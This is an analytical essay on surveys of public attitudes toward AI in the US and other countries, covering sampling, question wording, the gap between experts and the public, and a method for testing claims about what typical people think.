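The news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience combine six questions into a monthly index. The questions cover AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth, as well as support for AI development and for new data centres. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first index, from October 2026, was 41.8 out of 100. More than 7,300 people answered online.

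Different mixes of opinion can produce the same index score. If 50 represents an even balance, as the scale suggests, a score of 42 could mean that 42% of Americans are positive about AI and 58% negative, or that 16% are negative, 84% neutral and none positive. The individual questions are more informative. Positive answers led by 10 points on economic growth, and negative answers led by about 30 on jobs. An index can also stay the same while opinions change, for example if people become more hopeful about growth and more hostile to data centres.

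With over 7,000 respondents a month, the index can detect smaller changes than most polls. By the usual formula, a change of more than about 1.6 points between two months would be unlikely to be sampling error. But the formula doesn't account for changes in who chooses to answer, and a single reading in October can't show a trend. The index will be most useful if CivicScience keeps the questions and recruitment the same.

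### Twenty-five countries

Comparing countries is harder than comparing years because language, sampling and interview method can all differ at once. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries answered Pew's question about excitement and concern. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone in 13 countries and in person in 10. The American and Australian surveys used panels recruited at random, and most of the Americans answered online. The table shows ten of the countries. Its last column counts only people who chose one side.

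| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer | Excited, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 17% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 19% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 25% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
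| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 58% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 46% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 58% |

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) overstates this result. Italy had the same share of concerned people, and Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) were too close to the United States to distinguish from it. The surveys outside the US averaged about 1,180 people, so the margin of error for a difference from the American figure is at least 3.3 points. Americans were among the most concerned of the 25 populations.

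Many people in some countries gave no answer. Leaving them out raises the share of people who were mainly concerned in India from 19% to 26%. But even if everyone who didn't answer had been mainly concerned, the share would have been 45% in India, 44% in Nigeria and 37% in Israel, all below the 50% in the United States.

Differences between countries could also reflect national habits in answering questions. Survey researchers have found that people in some countries, including Japan, choose the middle of a scale more readily, while people in others prefer the ends. South Korea and Japan have the largest "equally" groups in Pew's survey, which may reflect habit or real ambivalence. A rough check is to leave out everyone who answered "equally." This changes the order of the countries in the table only a little, and South Koreans who chose a side were still far more positive than Americans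 who did.

Translation is harder to check. The French word *excité* and the Spanish *excitado* can suggest agitation or sexual arousal, so a translator might replace "excited" with a word closer to "enthusiastic", which could change how many people choose that answer. Pollsters often ask a second translator to translate the question back into English, which catches mistakes but may miss a difference in how strong the wording is. A difference of 4 or 5 points between two languages is therefore weak evidence of a difference in opinion, even when it exceeds the margin of error.

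### Online samples abroad

Ipsos interviews people online in most countries. According to its methods notes, the samples in several of these countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Ipsos advises readers to treat those results as the views of a more "connected" part of the public.

In *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), Poushter, Fagan and Corichi report for Pew that 20% of Greeks who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. A survey that reached only the first group would suggest that concern is about as low in Greece as in India. In many countries, people with less education or less internet use were more concerned, and in some they were also less likely to answer. So even a random sample may understate concern in those countries.

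Online surveys can be even more misleading about how many people use AI. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found that over 80% of employees in India and Nigeria regularly used AI at work. But in Pew's face-to-face interviews, only 46% of Indian adults and 61% of Nigerian adults said they had heard or read anything about AI. Employees may know more about AI than other adults, but the online samples must also have missed much of the workforce. According to Stanford HAI, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated.

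The study found that the differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out sampling bias, because people who answer online may still use AI more than others of the same age and education, as in American opt-in panels.

### Is China optimistic and America pessimistic?

The common claim that people in China view AI more favorably than Americans do rests largely on Ipsos surveys. In a survey Ipsos published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese share rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, while the American share in 2025 was 42%. Pew's 25-country survey didn't include China, so it can't confirm the comparison.

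The sample alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Suppose the Chinese respondents represented only the connected 45% of the adult population, and nobody in the other 55% agreed with the statement. The national figure would be

$$0.45 \times 78\% \approx 35\%$$

which is the same as the American figure. If the connected group was any larger, or anyone outside it agreed, China would still be ahead. This assumes that the respondents were typical of connected Chinese people, which Ipsos can't guarantee with an opt-in panel.

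A habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain the gap either. Ipsos also asked whether AI products made people nervous, and anyone who agrees with everything would agree with that too. But in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, fewer than half of Chinese respondents said they were nervous, although China had one of the highest levels of excitement. Americans in the same survey were far more often nervous than excited.

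A more serious objection is that respondents may be reluctant to criticise AI, which would produce this pattern of high excitement and low nervousness. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and some respondents may doubt that their answers are anonymous. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "AI is developing too fast". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so they don't have to admit to agreeing with the extra one. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with it. If far fewer people agree when asked directly, some respondents are probably hiding their view.

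Until someone does this for AI, "Chinese internet users report much more positive views of AI than Americans do" is a safer claim than one about all Chinese people. The direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is very uncertain.

### Order and level

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, less than a week apart. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gallup's report was titled *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Both titles can be accurate, since people can feel positive about a technology they expect to destroy jobs.

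Even questions about general feelings toward AI give opposite impressions of world opinion. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, excited people outnumbered concerned people in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. The surveys covered different countries at different times, but the contrast is so large that question wording probably explains much of it. Neither survey alone is therefore a safe basis for saying that the world is optimistic or worried about AI.

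The relative position of the United States is more consistent. Ipsos found less excitement and more nervousness in North America and Europe than in much of Asia, and Diego-Rosell reports high levels of worry in Western countries. In a poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the largest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse. These surveys used different questions, and Pew's used random samples, so a single flaw in method is unlikely to explain why Americans are near the negative end in all of them.

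It is less certain that rich countries in general are more worried. Lippert reports that concerns are especially widespread in high-income countries. But in Pew's 2025 data, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer narrows that gap slightly. National income was a poor guide to how worried a country was, as the share ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy among the high-income countries alone.

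## Checking a claim about the typical citizen

Many claims about what ordinary people think of AI come from people who haven't looked at a survey. They go by the opinions they hear, most of which come from a vocal minority. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 love AI, 200 hate it and 700 have mild views. If those with strong views post about AI ten times a month and everyone else posts once, the group writes 3,700 posts a month, and 2,000 of these (54%) come from people who hate AI. Someone who read every post could conclude that most people hate AI, when only 20% do.

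*Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens* (Fornaro, 2025) describes earlier research in which American politicians and senior congressional staff also overestimated how conservative voters were. One explanation is that conservative voters contact their representatives more often. Another is that politicians assume voters agree with them, an error psychologists call the false consensus effect.

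People can also overestimate how much the public disagrees with them. *Our current big stupid*, a post written for people who fear an AI catastrophe, complains that this community used to think it gauche to ask governments to outlaw dangerous AI. The community had no plans ready when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation.

### How far insiders are from the public

People who work in AI mostly talk to each other, and their views are unusual. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. In the table, the questions about jobs and the country as a whole covered the next 20 years.

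| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| I am more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| I am highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
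| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

If an expert asked ten colleagues about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, typically about seven would answer positively. If the expert asked ten randomly chosen adults, seven or more would answer positively only about once in 500 tries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for 80,000 Hours, admitted that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels.

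Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It couldn't weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so the percentages describe only the experts who replied. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, including 63% of the men and 36% of the women, so about three quarters of them must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Experts also make their living from AI, and people who think it is harmful may have avoided the field or left it.

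On some questions, the experts were no more hopeful than the public. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. About six in ten of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, so an insider would be wrong to assume that the public wants much stricter rules than experts do. Insiders also disagree with one another. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

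### Leo Gao's surveys

The AI researcher Leo Gao tested his guesses about other people by asking them. *My hobby* describes how this began in late 2024, when he and his friends argued about how unusual their circle was. Gao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. He stopped people in the conference hall and asked what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63% knew.

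With only 38 people, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the share who knew could have been anywhere from 48% to 78%, a range that just includes Gao's guess of one half. In 2025 he repeated the survey with 115 people, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points. The 38 also weren't a random sample, because he chose whom to stop, and he noticed that people's enthusiasm for answering depended on which friend was with him. Knowing what an abbreviation stands for also isn't the same as knowing the idea, which some researchers may know by another name.

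Gao then paid a polling company to ask Americans his questions online. The company weighted the answers to match census figures. These are some of the results. Most of the remaining respondents were undecided.

| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health, with the option to change your mind | 66% | 14% |
| Everyone works only on what they like and still lives well | 51% | 25% |
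| Everyone earns ten times as much as now | 39% | 19% |
| Having your body preserved after death for later revival | 27% | 46% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |
| Building AI that repeatedly improves itself | 12% | 69% |

Gao expected living forever to be deeply unpopular, but respondents favored it by more than four to one. He expected over 80% to welcome a world without scarcity, but only 51% did. When he rewrote that question so that goods appeared by magic and nobody lost anything, support fell to 38%. He also expected far more people to worry about losing their jobs to AI than about humans losing control of it, but 56% worried about jobs and 57% about control. Since he guessed too low on some questions and too high on others, he couldn't have corrected his guesses by shifting them all in one direction.

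In mid-2025, 25% of Gao's respondents thought AGI would ever be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Gao's post, *my hobby running deranged surveys*, puts his samples at 200 to 500 people. At those sizes, the margin of error for the 10-point rise is 5.6 to 8.9 points before accounting for weighting. The rise is probably real if the samples were near 500, but with 200 people and weights as uneven as Annenberg's, it could be chance.

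Gao's individual percentages are harder to trust than the change between them. Gao's question described superhuman AI and asked whether it was possible. Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey briefed people first, and 67% thought somebody would develop superhuman AI, about twice Gao's higher figure.

Gao lists several limits. People's answers about imaginary situations predict poorly what they would do, wording can change a result a lot, and some respondents may be joking. The company also refused some of his questions and made him soften one that mentioned being able to die at any time. Its terms forbid him to publish results alongside its name, so readers have to trust his numbers and can't check how the company recruits people. His polls are therefore better evidence that an AI researcher can misjudge the public than of exactly what the public thinks.

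### Guessing what other people believe

Researchers can test a second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe, by asking people to estimate public opinion and comparing their estimates with a poll. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) did this with 6,119 adults from an Ipsos panel in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They took the true figures from national polls by a Yale research programme from the same year. Those polls used the same policy descriptions and survey company, so a slanted description should have affected both the estimates and the true figures.

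| View | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned to the public | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people underestimated support, depending on the question. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', as the false consensus effect would predict, but even Democrats put support below half. People in more conservative states and those who followed conservative news also gave lower estimates, even when Sparkman and colleagues controlled for respondents' own politics. That fits the idea that people judge the country by what they see nearby, though the researchers call their evidence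 on causes preliminary.

Some errors of this kind need no bias at all. A person who has no idea may say 50%, and a person with a vague idea may start at 50 and move part of the way towards the truth. If the true share is *p* and people move a fraction *k* of the way, their estimate is

$$50 + k\,(p-50)$$

For a true share of 66%, this gives an estimate between 50% and 66%. The climate estimates were below 50%, so uncertainty alone can't explain them. People asked to estimate "support" may have pictured committed supporters, while the polls also counted people who only mildly approved.

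Misjudgements can also be much smaller. In February 2023, Fornaro asked 1,536 adults how much Americans supported access to abortion in seven situations, and then asked for their own views. The largest error was about access for women who already had children and wanted no more. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support was 0.07 and people's average estimate was −0.12, a difference of 0.19. People who called themselves "pro-life" made the largest errors, even though they knew their own views were further from the middle than most people's.

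Research on AI has tested second-order beliefs mainly on whether machines could be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pain. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system would have subjective experience by 2034, while the others gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%. Everyone then estimated the median answers of the American adults and the AI researchers.

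| Forecast | Group | Actual median | Researchers' median estimate | Public's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability by 2034 | Public | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | AI researchers | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | Public | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

When estimating probabilities, both groups thought other people expected conscious AI sooner than those people really did. This could be a real misjudgement, or some respondents may have had no idea and answered 50%. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the form of the question caused the errors.

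When estimating years, each group was exactly right about its own answers and too early about the other group's. A group could be right about itself even if its members didn't know what their peers thought. If everyone assumed that their peers agreed with them, the group's median estimate would equal its median answer.

Specialists can underestimate how likely their colleagues think a development is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked experts how likely "digital minds", meaning computers with subjective experience, were by 2040, and what the median answer in their own group would be. Experts in AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%.

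Nobody seems to have published a direct test on AI's risks or benefits, in which Americans estimate how many others worry about AI or want more regulation. Pew could easily run one by asking its yearly question about excitement and concern, then asking a separate sample what percentage of adults gave each answer. Estimates of the mainly excited share, which is 9%, would be a better test than estimates of the concerned share, which is 52%, because someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would be nearly right about the latter.

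Correcting people's beliefs about what others think or do may not change much. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes an experiment in which telling participants how many other people supported or took climate action had no obvious effect on how much they donated. Errors in these beliefs can also go in either direction. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change, but *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports both underestimates and overestimates of how much others do about it. Nobody can therefore assume that the public's view of AI is stronger, or weaker, than people think.

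### A procedure for checking

A writer who says that "everyone" thinks something usually means "most people", and refuting the literal claim takes one counterexample and teaches nothing. It is more useful to begin with the strongest version that the writer could reasonably defend, and then:

1. Restate the claim as a survey question with answer options, including any middle position. If no result could count against the claim, a survey can't test it.
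2. Name the population. Adults, voters and workers can have different medians.
3. Find at least two probability surveys by different organisations that ask about the same thing. Two news articles about one poll count as one survey.
4. Find the median answer, and check whether sampling error or the people who weren't sure could change it.
5. Check how strongly people feel, and whether they raise the subject themselves.
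6. Write down the strongest claim that the evidence allows, with the date.

Sometimes there is not enough evidence for the third step. The checker can still report what weaker evidence suggests, as long as they weaken the claim to match.

### Do Americans hate AI?

*The Grand AI Disconnect*, published by the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, says that companies are pouring money into AI, "and yet everyone basically hates it". Its evidence is that about 80% of Americans want robust regulation and fewer than 20% expect AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years.

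Neither figure measures hatred. People can want strict rules for something without hating it, as they do with aircraft, and someone who doesn't expect a positive impact may expect a mixed one or be unsure. A reasonable version of the claim is that the typical adult has a strongly negative view of AI. A survey could test this with a question that offers five answers from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle.

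In both of its 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked a random sample about AI's effect on the country, and the median answer was the middle option. Ipsos offered no middle option in October, and its median respondent called AI bad for society. The typical American therefore rates AI's effect as neutral or mildly negative, depending on whether the pollster offers a neutral answer.

The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that, looking ten years ahead, 22% of Americans expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 20% a somewhat negative one, 11% a somewhat positive one and 7% a very positive one. The article's figures for mental health, utility costs and China match Annenberg's, so it almost certainly describes the same research. In Ipsos's independent survey, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society. In either survey, the share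 with a strongly negative view would have to more than double to include the median person.

Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, also claims that opinion has changed. In Pew's yearly series, opinion did turn against AI, but mostly between December 2022 and summer 2023, three years before his article, and it has hardly moved since.

The evidence supports the claim that in 2026 more Americans were negative than positive about AI, and that about one in five was strongly negative. A writer who wants to stress the hostility could add that strongly negative views were at least three times as common as strongly positive ones.

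### Do ordinary people ever think about advanced AI?

In the post about his surveys, Gao writes that "normal people don't spend that much time thinking about things like AGI". He calls this well known, and people in AI often say something similar. A stronger version of the claim is that ordinary people *never* think about AI more capable than humans.

A poll could test the claim by asking how often people have thought about such AI in the past month, with answers from "never" to "every day". Pollsters don't seem to have asked this, so nobody knows the median. The available evidence on what people mention on their own favours Gao's milder version. About 1% of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, and when Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots. The large gap between his result on superhuman AI and Bryson Gillette's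 also suggests that many people hadn't settled on a view.

"Never" goes too far. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. According to 80,000 Hours, 17% of those people mentioned losing control of AI. As a share of all adults, that is

$$0.57 \times 0.17 \approx 10\%$$

Some of the people who rated the risks higher may not have been thinking of superhuman machines. Yam quotes one who worried that governments would be too slow to "regulate and control" the technology. But she also says that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films about machines that turn on people. Someone who thinks of those films when a pollster asks about AI has at least considered the idea of superhuman machines. The people who rated the risks lower weren't asked this question,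 so some of them may have had the same thought.

Far more people express fear of AI when a pollster asks about it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. This result is compatible with Gao's remark, because a person can believe in a danger and rarely think about it. The title's word "terrified" is harder to defend, since terrified people would presumably mention AI more often when asked about the country's problems.

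Most Americans probably give little thought to AI more capable than humans, though up to one in ten mentioned losing control of AI when Pew asked about its risks in 2025. This doesn't mean the public has no objection to such AI, since only 6% of Gao's own respondents thought that building superintelligence was a good idea.

### Does the typical voter want AI stopped?

Some writers infer from people's dislike of AI that they want to be rid of it. Wilkins (2026) comes close to this in *The More People Learn About AI*, with a headline about people wanting AI "out of their lives". The claim that the typical voter wants AI *development* stopped goes further and needs its own evidence, because a person can want AI out of their own life and still be content for hospitals and laboratories to use it.

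A fair question would offer four answers in order: speed development up, keep the current pace, slow it down or stop it. The population of interest is voters, but the best probability survey on pace, the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News reported in October, covers all adults. This difference matters less than usual because a majority of each party's supporters answered "too fast", so any mix of the two groups would also have a majority.

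That poll's results don't show how many people want slower development and how many want none. About 97% of adults answered, and 64% of all adults said "too fast". For "stop" to be the median answer, at least half of those who answered, or 48.5% of all adults, would have to choose it. That is more than three quarters of those who said "too fast", which is very unlikely because CBS found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it. CBS used YouGov's opt-in panel, so a second probability survey that offered both options would make the conclusion firmer.

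The evidence for the claim is much stronger if it refers only to superhuman AI. Three quarters of Gao's respondents thought building it was a bad idea, and 63% in the 2023 AIMS survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. However, both surveys used opt-in samples, and only about 30% in Bryson Gillette's survey said nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

People can also think something is a bad idea without wanting the government to forbid it. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems, while 41% disagreed. Far more people (66%) wanted governments to regulate them immediately. Gao's 75% may therefore include many people who would oppose a ban.

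Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the typical voter wants AI development in general to go more slowly, but not that they want it to stop. It is reasonable to say that most Americans oppose building superhuman AI at least until someone shows that it is safe. Anyone making that second claim should note that the evidence comes from weaker samples and that the answer depends heavily on whether "until it's safe" is one of the options.
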